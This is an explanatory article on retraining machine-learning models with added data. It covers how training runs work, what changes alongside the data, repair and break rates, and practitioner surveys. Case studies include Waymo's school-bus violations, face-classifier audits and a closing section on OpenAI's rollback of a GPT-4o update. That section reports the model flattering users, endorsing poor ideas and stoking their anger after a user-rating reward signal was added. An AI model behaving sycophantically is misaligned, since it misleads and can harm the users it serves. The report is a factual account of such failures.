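# Retraining on added data as the default fix for faulty machine-learning models

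## How retraining on added data works and what it changes

Retraining on added data is the usual way to correct a machine-learning model that makes mistakes in service. Suppose an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into fixed categories, keeps mistaking cats for dogs. The team collects several thousand more cat pictures, labels them, adds them to the original training pictures and trains the model again. The new version mistakes fewer cats for dogs, so the team puts it into service and considers the fault fixed. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) uses this same confusion as a test case and calls retraining the most popular way of fixing neural networks. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2023), which covers a classifier of car images at Fujitsu, also states that a fix "usually involves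 retraining".

It is less clear that the cat pictures fixed the model. The second training run may also have been longer than the first or started from different weights, and random factors certainly differed between the runs. Each of these differences can change the error rate.

### Inside a training run

A neural network turns the pixel values of a picture into an answer by multiplying and adding them through many layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a modest image classifier has about ten million. To set them, the training program runs a labelled picture through the network and computes the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the label. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and moves the weight that way. In practice, the program combines the losses from a batch of pictures before changing the weights,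 and each such change is called an update. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the case of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which make 20 updates per epoch.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights; at 0.3 the steps are three times as long as at 0.1. Engineers usually vary the rate during training according to a learning-rate schedule. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) describes the common pattern for language models, in which the rate rises to its maximum during a short warm-up, usually over at most 1% of the data, and then falls along a smooth curve to a tenth of the maximum. Training therefore ends with small steps, and anyone who resumes it has to decide whether to raise the rate again.

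Chance also affects retraining. The weights start from random values, and the program shuffles the examples, so the batches and their order differ from run to run.

Teams update a model on a training set of labelled data, use a separate validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep a test set for the final evaluation. Studies of model repair add a repair set, which contains labelled examples kept apart from the training and test data and used only to fix the model. Tokui and colleagues split the original training data into five parts and used one as the repair set, while Nakagawa and colleagues divided 10,186 car images among all four sets. If a team finds failures in the test set and then trains on those same images, it no longer has a fair measure of how the model handles new ones.

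### Four procedures with one name

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) defines retraining as updating a previously trained model "on newer or additional data". This ranges from a new training run on the whole dataset to a series of small updates, which can be hard to distinguish from continual learning. For the cat classifier, "retraining" could mean any of four things.

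| Procedure | Starting weights | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch on old plus new data | Random | Old pictures and new cat pictures |
| Continued training on old plus new data | Deployed model's | Old pictures and new cat pictures |
| Continued training on the new data alone | Deployed model's | New cat pictures |
| Continued training on old data only | Deployed model's | Old pictures |

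The first two use identical data, but continued training can produce a less accurate model than starting afresh. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on half of their training pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then continued on all of them. Its accuracy on held-out pictures was 51.7%, against 56.2% for a network trained from the start on the full set. With a different optimiser, the rule that turns losses into weight changes, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The continued runs fitted the training pictures just as well and did worse only on new ones. Some settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting over.

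Continuing training from the old weights can preserve more of a model's correct answers than retraining from scratch. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) doubled the training images per category for a classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Retraining from scratch cut the error rate from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the test images went from right to wrong. Continuing from the old weights gave a higher error rate, 24.92%, but only 3.28% of the images went from right to wrong. Continuing can also produce a better model of the new data. Gupta and colleagues continued training a language model on a new text collection and got a lower loss on that text than a model trained on it from scratch. However, the model trained from scratch had never processed the older collection, so it had trained on about half as much text in total.

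Continuing to train a model on only the new data takes little compute, but the model may forget what it learned earlier. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of such updates to Diffusion Planner, a neural network that plans a car's path. They added small modules to the network and trained them on seven groups of driving logs, one group after another. The original planner passed 48 of 56 simulated scenarios. After the updates, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed 2 that it had failed before. When the updates also included 512 stored samples from each earlier group, a technique called replay, the planner failed only 1 of the 48 and passed 2 that it had failed before. The decline without replay depended heavily on the order of the groups. The original planner's driving score was 0.823, and it fell to 0.318 with the groups in their first order and to 0.776 with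 the order reversed.

Continuing to train the model on only its old data can serve as a control run, because it matches the fix in every respect except that it adds no cat pictures. Any improvement in the control run can't be credited to the added data.

### What changes along with the data

Suppose the cat classifier's original training set held 50,000 pictures, 5,000 of them cats, and the team trained for ten epochs in batches of 100. That makes 5,000 updates. The team now adds 5,000 cat pictures and continues from the deployed weights for ten more epochs on all 55,000. Compared with the first run, or with the model it produced, the following have changed:

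- which examples the model trains on, with cats now 18% of the set instead of 10%, which may by itself push the model towards answering "cat";
- how many examples there are;
- how often the model has gone over them, since each old picture has now had twenty passes and the weights have had 10,500 updates in all;
- the starting weights, random the first time and already trained the second;
- the learning rate, which the team either raised again or left low;
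- the random order of the examples.

The extra updates are a confound, a second cause that changes along with the added data, so higher accuracy does not by itself show which of the two produced it. Tokui and colleagues trained their original models for only ten epochs and point out that more training would have raised accuracy with or without the extra data. They therefore retrained from scratch for the same number of epochs.

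At a fixed batch size, training for the same number of epochs on a larger set still takes more updates. Ten epochs over 55,000 pictures take 5,500 updates; if the team stops at 5,000, each picture gets about nine passes instead of ten. No run on the larger set can match the old one in both epochs and updates, so a claim that two runs had a matched budget is hard to interpret unless the unit is given. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) compares a network that trains for 70 epochs on part of CIFAR-10 and then 70 on the whole set with one that has the whole set throughout, so the two runs match in epochs but differ in updates. Li and colleagues matched updates instead, at 32,420 per full run, but the runs with replay processed 19% more samples.

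Raising the learning rate can make a model worse even when the data stays the same. Gupta and colleagues took a language model trained on a text collection called the Pile and continued training it on the Pile at a higher learning rate. The loss rose and did not recover within the run. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports a peak rise in loss of 0.1 in such a test, against 0.35 when the text changed too. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), every warm-up schedule tried at the start of continued training lowered a language model's accuracy. A team that continues training on new pictures and then finds more errors on the old kind may blame the new pictures for errors caused by the learning-rate schedule.

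Models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, which is called run-to-run variation. Yan and colleagues compared two 152-layer networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images.

### Repairs and regressions

An accuracy figure hides such reversals because a newly correct input offsets a newly wrong one. Comparing the two models' results on each input reveals them. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts test inputs into four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only the new model is right, or only the old model is right. An input in the last group is a regression, sometimes called a negative flip.

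The repair rate is the share of previously wrong inputs that the fixed model gets right, and the break rate is the share of previously correct inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose the cat classifier gets 8,000 of 10,000 test pictures right, and retraining has a repair rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%. Retraining then fixes 600 of the 2,000 failures and breaks 400 of the 8,000 successes. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, a net gain of 200 pictures, although 1,000 pictures switched between right and wrong.

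The two percentages look comparable and are not, because they refer to groups of different size. If *a* is the old accuracy, *r* the repair rate and *b* the break rate, then

change in accuracy = *r* × (1 − *a*) − *b* × *a*.

The better the old model is, the more the second term matters. The calculation below uses 10,000 test pictures and the same two rates throughout.

| Accuracy before | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Accuracy after | Break rate that would cancel the repairs |
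|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 250 | 62.5% | 30% |
| 80% | 600 | 400 | 82% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 300 | 450 | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 150 | 475 | 91.75% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 30 | 495 | 94.35% | 0.3% |

A fix that improves a mediocre model would make a good one much worse. Some studies divide the number of regressions by all test inputs instead of only the previously correct ones, and call the result the negative flip rate. In the cat example, the negative flip rate is 4% and the break rate is 5%.

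Retraining can fix a sizable share of a model's failures through run-to-run variation alone. Yan and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network twice on the same ImageNet data. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet the first model was right and the second wrong on 6.44% of the test images, which implies that the reverse was true for about 6.4%. The second run therefore fixed 21% of the first model's failures and broke 9% of its successes with no new data. A team that retrains on added data and reports a fifth of its failures fixed does not yet seem to have evidence that the new data had any effect.

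How much regressions matter depends on how the model is used. Nakagawa and colleagues note that a customer might demand either that overall accuracy not fall or that no individual case in the repaired category go from right to wrong. Customers used to ordinary software may expect the second without realising how hard it is to meet. The cat classifier at 82% meets the first demand but could fail the second badly.

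### Targeted repair

Researchers most often compare retraining with targeted repair, which tries to correct chosen failures while changing little else, often by editing a few weights. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) objects that retraining can change a network arbitrarily and introduce new faults. It calls for an efficient method that corrects the network's behaviour on known failures and similar inputs without changing its behaviour on dissimilar ones. In *Arachne* (2019), an early method of this kind, a repair attempt counts as successful only if it fixes at least one failure and causes no new ones.

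Later methods allow some correct predictions to break. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) edited 472 weights in an image classifier and on average repaired 74.7% of the targeted failures while breaking 1.5% of the correct predictions. The repair rate covers only the chosen type of failure, which makes it even harder to compare with the break rate. In the best case, the method fixed 20 of 21 targeted test images but broke about 80 of some 9,100 that had been classified correctly, a break rate of 0.9%. The edit may also have fixed other errors, which the repair rate does not count. Ishimoto and colleagues present targeted repair as a complement to full retraining, for use when a particular failure matters more than average performance or when time and data are short.

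## Surveys and interviews: why teams add data and retrain

Researchers who call retraining the usual fix seldom cite evidence. Tokui and colleagues and Nakagawa and colleagues both make this claim without a survey to support it. Both papers present an alternative to retraining, and the two Fujitsu teams share several members, so this is close to a single opinion. Studies that asked practitioners how they handle faulty models provide better evidence, though they are small and most focused on another subject, such as fairness or testing. They support the claim that teams usually retrain. The evidence that teams try adding new data first is more mixed, because experienced engineers often begin with something else.

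### Collecting more data to fix unfair models

The clearest figure comes from research on fairness. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners online. They defined a fairness problem as any case where a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may consider undesirable. Only 21% of the respondents worked on teams that had tried to fix such a problem in their own product. Of these, 73% (roughly 41 of 56 people) said their team had collected more training data, which made it the most common strategy.

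The 73% counts attempts to fix a fault by collecting data, whether or not they worked. Some teams may also have changed the model at the same time, and the survey figure can't separate the two. The sample wasn't random either. Holstein and colleagues emailed contacts at over 40 companies, asked them to pass the survey on, and advertised it on social media. They sought some interviewees on teams whose products had attracted press coverage for unfair behaviour, and they warn that they may have reached unusually motivated people. The share might well be lower for other kinds of error, because fairness problems suggest a lack of data more than most faults do. If a model does badly on one group of people, a shortage of examples from that group is an obvious possible cause.

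In the interviews, many participants said the most important place to intervene was the training data, not the model. A product manager working on image captioning, in which software writes descriptions of pictures, said their team started with data collection by default, but a developer on another captioning team called data collection a "last resort" because of the cost.

Even a team that knows what data is missing can find it hard to add. One captioning system, used around the world, recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major ones from others. A developer on the team explained that it sounds easy to "just add some more images", but nobody there knew what all of these people looked like. The developer could recognise Beyoncé but not a celebrity from Taiwan who had too few pictures in the training set, so could not fix the gap. An engineer working on automated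 essay scoring had a similar problem. To score African American students fairly, the model had to be trained on examples of such students scoring highly, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted a way to find them without paying people to score every essay.

Teams also had little idea how much data would be enough. The first captioning team's product manager described its estimates as "hope and trial and error", and the developer added that they were often wrong and that an answer could take two weeks. Two-thirds of survey respondents said that help estimating this would be very useful. When an answer can take that long, a team has little reason to do another training run just to find out why the last one worked.

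The same developer had also seen changes to data or models make a product subtly worse for users even when the measurements improved. Some teams preferred local patches for this reason. The captioning team found that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced the error to an imbalance in the training data. Although its product manager had named data collection as the default, the team didn't collect more pictures of female doctors. It replaced "doctor" and "nurse" in the output with "healthcare professional". In the survey, 40% reported trying measures of this kind, which limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

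### When the fix is also the test

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, looked more closely at how engineers decide what is wrong with a model. They interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for about an hour each. All had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, although four had built only a few computer-vision models. In the scenario given to every participant, an intern has built a classifier to help blind people by recognising whether a picture shows a bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen or living room. The intern has left, and the participant must decide whether the model is ready for use and, if not, what to do.

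The participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused, and sample pictures with the model's answers and the correct ones. Balayn and colleagues had planted several faults in the scenario. The training pictures came from the web and looked more polished than users' own photos of their homes would. Every living room in the training set contained a television and no other room did, so the model could have learned to identify living rooms by their televisions.

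Software engineers normally debug by forming a hypothesis about the cause, devising a test, running it and then making the correction. Most of the 18 participants left out the separate test, and often proposed to make the correction and see whether the model improved. Only three described another way of testing a suspected cause.

One of the three gave an example about white kitchens, which also shows what goes wrong without a separate test. Suppose the model misses some kitchens, and an engineer suspects that it has learned to recognise kitchens by their white surfaces. If the correction serves as the test, the work goes like this:

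1. The engineer guesses that the training set has too few kitchens in other colours.
2. The team adds pictures of such kitchens and retrains the model.
3. The new model recognises more kitchens than the old one.
4. The team concludes that the fix worked and that the guess was therefore right.

The last step does not follow, because the team is using one observation, the better result in step 3, to support two claims. These are that the new pictures improved the model and that the colour of the kitchens had caused the errors. The same result could come from the extra updates, from having more kitchens of any colour, or from a luckier order of examples. A disappointing result is just as hard to interpret, since the guess about colour may be right but the team may have added too few pictures or chosen a poor learning rate. Because the team tests its diagnosis only by applying the fix, it can't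 check either against the other.

The participant's method was to cover the parts of a picture that are not white and see whether the model's probability for "kitchen" goes up. If it does, the model probably relies on whiteness, and the team has grounds for collecting pictures of kitchens in other colours. The weights stay the same, so neither extra training nor chance differences between training runs can explain the change. The test also needs only a few passes through the network, while each retraining attempt needs a whole training run. However, a picture with large areas blanked out may resemble nothing in the training set, and the model may be reacting to the blanks. Even a clear result shows only what the model relies on, and adding new pictures might not change that. Participants found such tests difficult, which may be why so few proposed them.

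A team can reasonably defend fixing a model before investigating the fault. Its job is to ship a better model, and if the new one is better, the reason may not matter much. The cost is likely to come later, when the team pays for more pictures of the same kind because the first batch appeared to work.

These findings are based on what people said they would do, and nobody trained a model during the interview. An engineer working on a real product with a deadline might test more or less than these answers suggest.

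Experience strongly affected where participants looked first. Those who had built many vision models started with the network's structure, its training settings and simple statistics about the data, and looked at the images themselves last. Less experienced participants started with the data because they knew it best. One hoped "stronger data" would let the model learn something deeper, and admitted not knowing how to improve the model itself. Some assumed better data would fix every failure, but a network whose settings suited a small training set may fit a larger one poorly.

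Balayn and colleagues sort the proposed corrections into four kinds: changing the dataset, the training settings, the structure of the model, or the system around it, for instance by building a separate model for two rooms that the first one confuses. They describe retraining as the next step in each case. Retraining was therefore close to universal in this group, but adding data was one of several options, and the experts most favoured adjusting the model.

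### Newer interviews and language models

Most of this evidence is older than the widespread use of large language models. Holstein and colleagues published three years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of their participants worked on chatbots and translation, but those systems had little in common with today's. Balayn and colleagues published in 2023 and asked only about an image classifier. A team with a faulty language model can often rewrite the instructions it gives the model instead of retraining it, an option that neither study covered.

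Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, do include language models. They interviewed 15 practitioners at 15 companies in five countries, for 45 to 70 minutes each, and asked what makes it hard to keep models correct, robust, fair and so on. Data imbalance, where some categories have far fewer examples than others, was a major obstacle to correctness and robustness. Practitioners dealt with it partly through active learning, in which the current model helps choose the new examples that people should label. They also used simple rules to make altered copies of existing examples, and they resampled the data, repeating or dropping examples to even out the categories. Resampling adds no new information to the training set, so if practitioners count it as a data fix, some of what they call better data is the old data in different proportions.

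Wang and colleagues then asked 50 practitioners, recruited through the paid-study website Prolific, whether they agreed with the study's eight findings. Respondents broadly agreed with seven and partly with the other. But agreeing with a ready-made statement is weaker evidence than describing one's own work. The interviewees also tended to work on older uses of machine learning, such as fraud detection, recommendations and advertising, and only two had job titles in language processing. This literature still contains little about how teams that build on language models usually fix faults.

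Two further studies deal with maintenance directly. In *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025), You, Wang and colleagues asked 22 developers from different fields what made it hard to test models that change over time, what they did about it and what further help they wanted. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a preliminary study, based on surveys and interviews, of how developers test, debug and repair networks. It starts from the premise that researchers have built many debugging tools but gathered little or no evidence of how well they work in practice.

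### Why retraining on added data is the default

The interviews suggest four reasons for the default. They come from separate studies, so it is hard to know how much each one counts.

A team can add data without knowing why its model fails. Holstein and colleagues found that teams often struggled to isolate the cause of a fairness problem, especially when they saw the model as a black box. They had little to help them choose between switching to another model, collecting more data, adjusting the outputs and changing what the training rewarded. Several had lost a lot of time on approaches that didn't work. A team with a folder of pictures its model got wrong can at least look for more like them. It still has to recognise and label what it finds, and the celebrity fix ran into trouble at that step.

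Teams also already have a process for adding data. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, describes the engineers' work as a continual loop: collect and label data, run experiments to improve the model, evaluate it through several stages of deployment, and watch for drops in performance. New examples can go straight into that loop, and they can be cheap. One of Balayn and colleagues' experts pointed out that a company can buy labels from online workers, whereas changing the model takes a specialist's time. The same expert would change the model in medical imaging, where each scan comes from a patient and the team can't just order more.

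Targeted repair can require information that the retraining loop does not supply. Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover, a repair method that compares the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. Nakagawa and colleagues tried to use it on Fujitsu's car images, but nobody had recorded the training history, so they had to use a simplified version. They then searched by hand through 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. When they allowed no regressions in either the training or the test data, the method repaired very few images, sometimes one or none.

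Retraining on more data also tends to raise average accuracy. Tokui and colleagues retrained models in nine combinations of network and dataset, and accuracy rose in all nine, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. A team that judges its fix by overall accuracy will therefore often count the fix as a success, whether or not it corrected the fault.

A team or its customers may need something other than average accuracy. Tokui and colleagues held an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies, who all agreed that it mattered to be able to repair particular kinds of failure. Some wanted to fix the type of failure on which the model did worst. Others cared about particular categories, since misreading a stop sign is worse than misreading most other signs, or about particular mistakes, such as taking some other sign for permission to go ahead. The workshop is weak evidence of demand,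 because the hosts were developing a method for this purpose, and it is no evidence of what the companies do. But if these practitioners meant what they said, they wanted targeted repairs, which plain retraining does not promise.

The remaining reason is that few practitioners know about the alternatives or trust them. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 22 interviews by You, Wang and colleagues to report that industry has not adopted published repair methods, and it gives two explanations. Practitioners doubt that the methods work, because researchers have tested them on different datasets and under different conditions, and in some cases used part of the test set to make the repair. They also fear that correcting errors will damage something else, such as the model's fairness, its resistance to small disturbances in the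 input, or answers that users already rely on.

Balayn and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Almost none of their participants used research tools for finding or fixing faults, mostly because they had never heard of them. Both explanations could be true of different people, since an engineer has to know about a method before distrusting it. Better publicity would help engineers who don't know about the tools, but it wouldn't resolve doubts about the evidence.

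Those doubts seem fair. For a benchmark, You, Mo and colleagues collected 36 published methods and had to leave out 19 because the code was not public or they could not reproduce or adapt the method. Their list also includes methods that retrain the model on examples selected or generated to resemble its failures. The complaint about low adoption covers these methods too, which complicates the idea that industry has chosen retraining over repair. By this account, companies that retrain on added data mostly don't use the published techniques for choosing which data to add.

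## Deployed systems before and after a fix

Most of the engineers Balayn and colleagues interviewed proposed correcting a model and seeing whether it improved. For a system already in service, that means comparing its failures before and after the fix. The public can seldom make this comparison, because companies rarely publish their models' errors. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is a partial exception. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, and school districts and federal agencies recorded the incidents.

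Waymo has described its fix as a software update and hasn't said whether it retrained a model, so the case can't show whether retraining works. But anyone judging a retrained model from its service record would face the same difficulties.

### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, extended. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. The car came out of a side street and turned left across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, according to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The agency had opened an investigation on 17 October.

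Waymo explained the behaviour in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out. The older features had not caused this behaviour until the release, which was meant to improve the software.

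Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company sent out a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them, so nobody had to bring one in. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that, days before the filing, the company had said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

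The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year and its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

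In early December, Waymo and the school district tried something closer to the usual remedy of collecting more data. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour session with seven district buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that the session had covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was reviewing what it had learned. It did not say that it had trained a model on the recordings. The Texas Tribune (2026) refers only to the session's "apparent goal" of helping the cars recognise bus signals. Because Waymo may not have trained on the new data, the later violations are not evidence that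 adding data failed.

By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, but Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, Reuters reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Most of the incidents the regulator had counted took place after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025.

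Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This reply does not contradict the regulator's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix.

### An incident count needs a count of encounters

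The regulator's "most" compares two periods of very different lengths. The fault first appeared in September 2025, about two months before Waymo finished the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose an agency counts 40 incidents in the ten weeks before a fix and 60 in the forty weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 4 to 1.5. If the cars also met twice as many stopped buses each week in the second period, the risk per encounter fell by about 80%.

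The quantity that matters is

violation rate = violations ÷ encounters with stopped school buses.

A change in either number can alter how a record looks. NHTSA says Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when the first investigation opened. The company has since entered more cities, including San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in early 2026, according to the Texas Tribune. School holidays reduce encounters with stopped school buses, so miles driven are a poor substitute for a count of encounters.

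The regulator apparently saw the need for this number, since NHTSA's letter of December 2025 asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's public figure is much vaguer. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) quotes its chief safety officer, who spoke in January of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Bot Mutiny points out that the regulator also marked the total number of incidents confidential in the document that opened the query. Outsiders therefore lack both numbers needed to calculate the rate of incidents per encounter.

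Austin offers a better record than the national count because Austin ISD, the school district, changed little about how it catches violations. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The district calculated that Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. Over the next eight weeks it recorded five more, where the old rate would have produced about 12. If violations occur independently, the old rate would produce five or fewer in eight weeks only about 2% of the time, so the drop looks like good evidence of improvement.

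But those eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If school buses ran in only five of them, the old rate would have produced between seven and eight violations, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 24% of the time. So the first two months of the Austin record don't show whether the update helped at all.

Waymo's record appears to have improved over the next two months. In early March a district police official told The Texas Tribune that the district had issued 25 tickets since August, only one more than the 24 violations it had confirmed in mid-January. Tickets and violations may not match exactly, and other reports from January differ by one or two, but a drop from 1.5 a week to almost none is too large to attribute to chance. If Waymo is right that it has had no citations since March, the improvement lasted into a new school year. Waymo's statement covers only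 violations that a camera recorded and the police then ticketed, though cameras were in place at least in Austin.

Fixes also often follow an unusually bad stretch, because that is when people demand them, so part of any improvement afterwards may be a return to normal. The risk of crediting the fix for that return seems smaller here, since Waymo's engineers identified a specific fault, but it would be larger for a team that retrains whenever its error count jumps.

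Human drivers might serve as a comparison group, because holidays affect them too. School Transportation News reports that Austin's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district began using the cameras to issue tickets. So violations can fall without any change to a car's software. These figures can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, as the company says, because that would also require a count of how often each group meets a stopped bus.

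A trial run can't easily replace the service record, because the failure is rare. If a car fails at one encounter in a thousand, a test of 100 encounters will show no failures about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs roughly 3,000 encounters with no failures. Two cars and seven buses can't produce that many in four hours, though their recordings of lights and stop arms may still be useful.

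### Several causes, and several changes at once

Even if Waymo published every encounter and the violation rate turned out to have fallen sharply, it would still be unclear what had lowered it. The November release corrected the fault Waymo had diagnosed, but according to the recall filing it also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around stopped school buses. Waymo has presumably released more software since, so the near-disappearance of violations after January could be due as much to a later release as to the November one.

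The violations probably had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation, and some may have had a different cause. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August release can't explain any that happened before it. If a fix completely removes one of three causes, the incident count may barely change, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the fix failed.

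One violation after the update clearly happened in a different way. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars when a situation is unclear. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

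A tally counts that incident against the November update, although the car had stopped and a person gave the wrong answer. More pictures of school buses might have helped indirectly, by making the software confident enough not to query an agent. Better training for the agents might also have worked, as might a rule that a car may not pass a possible school bus on one person's word. The tally is no basis for choosing among these fixes.

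The date of the fix is also unclear. Austin's letter lists five violations after 5 November, when Waymo gave its assurance, but the company was still updating cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software. The violations are stronger evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early than that the new software didn't work.

That staged release could have given Waymo a much better comparison. For twelve days, some of its cars ran the old software and others ran the new, on the same roads and school days. If Waymo didn't update one city before another, violations per encounter in both groups would have reflected the same holidays, weather and police attention. But twelve days would probably have produced too few violations for a firm answer, and the comparison would have tested the whole release. To isolate one change, Waymo would have needed a control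 version of the software that differed only in that change.

### Testing face classifiers twice on the same pictures

A fixed test set solves the problem of the missing encounters. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) used one to check whether companies had improved their products after public criticism. The criticism came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Its test set held 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did far worse on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

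Buolamwini and Gebru ran their test in the spring of 2017. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' current products and measured the error rates again.

| Program | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
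| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Chance can't plausibly explain changes this large. Face++ went from roughly 93 mistakes to 11 on the test set's about 270 pictures of darker-skinned women. A change in who used the products can't explain the results either, because the pictures were the same. This is far stronger evidence than the Waymo record on both points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two products that the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, error rates about as high as those of the audited products a year earlier. This suggests that public criticism prompted the audited companies to act, and that the whole industry had not improved together. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had also tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, because both may have improved a great deal from an even worse start.

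It is much less clear which technical change produced the improvement. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM said its new version used broader training data and had better recognition abilities. Both companies had therefore changed the data and the model together, so the figures cannot separate the two effects. Added data may well have been the main reason for the improvement, but people often cite this episode as proof that more representative data fixes a biased classifier, which is more than the figures show.

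Reusing a test set also carries a risk. By 2018 the companies knew which pictures critics would use, or at least what kind, so a company could have tuned its product to portraits of politicians without improving it as much on ordinary photographs. Nothing in the results shows that any company did this, but a set of faces the companies had not seen would have been a fairer test of the fix.

### Undoing an update to GPT-4o

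A company can also reverse a change and check whether the fault goes away. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged their anger or doubts. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Two days later, to limit the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

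In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The training also had a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that memory could sometimes make the problem worse. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they might have caused the fault.

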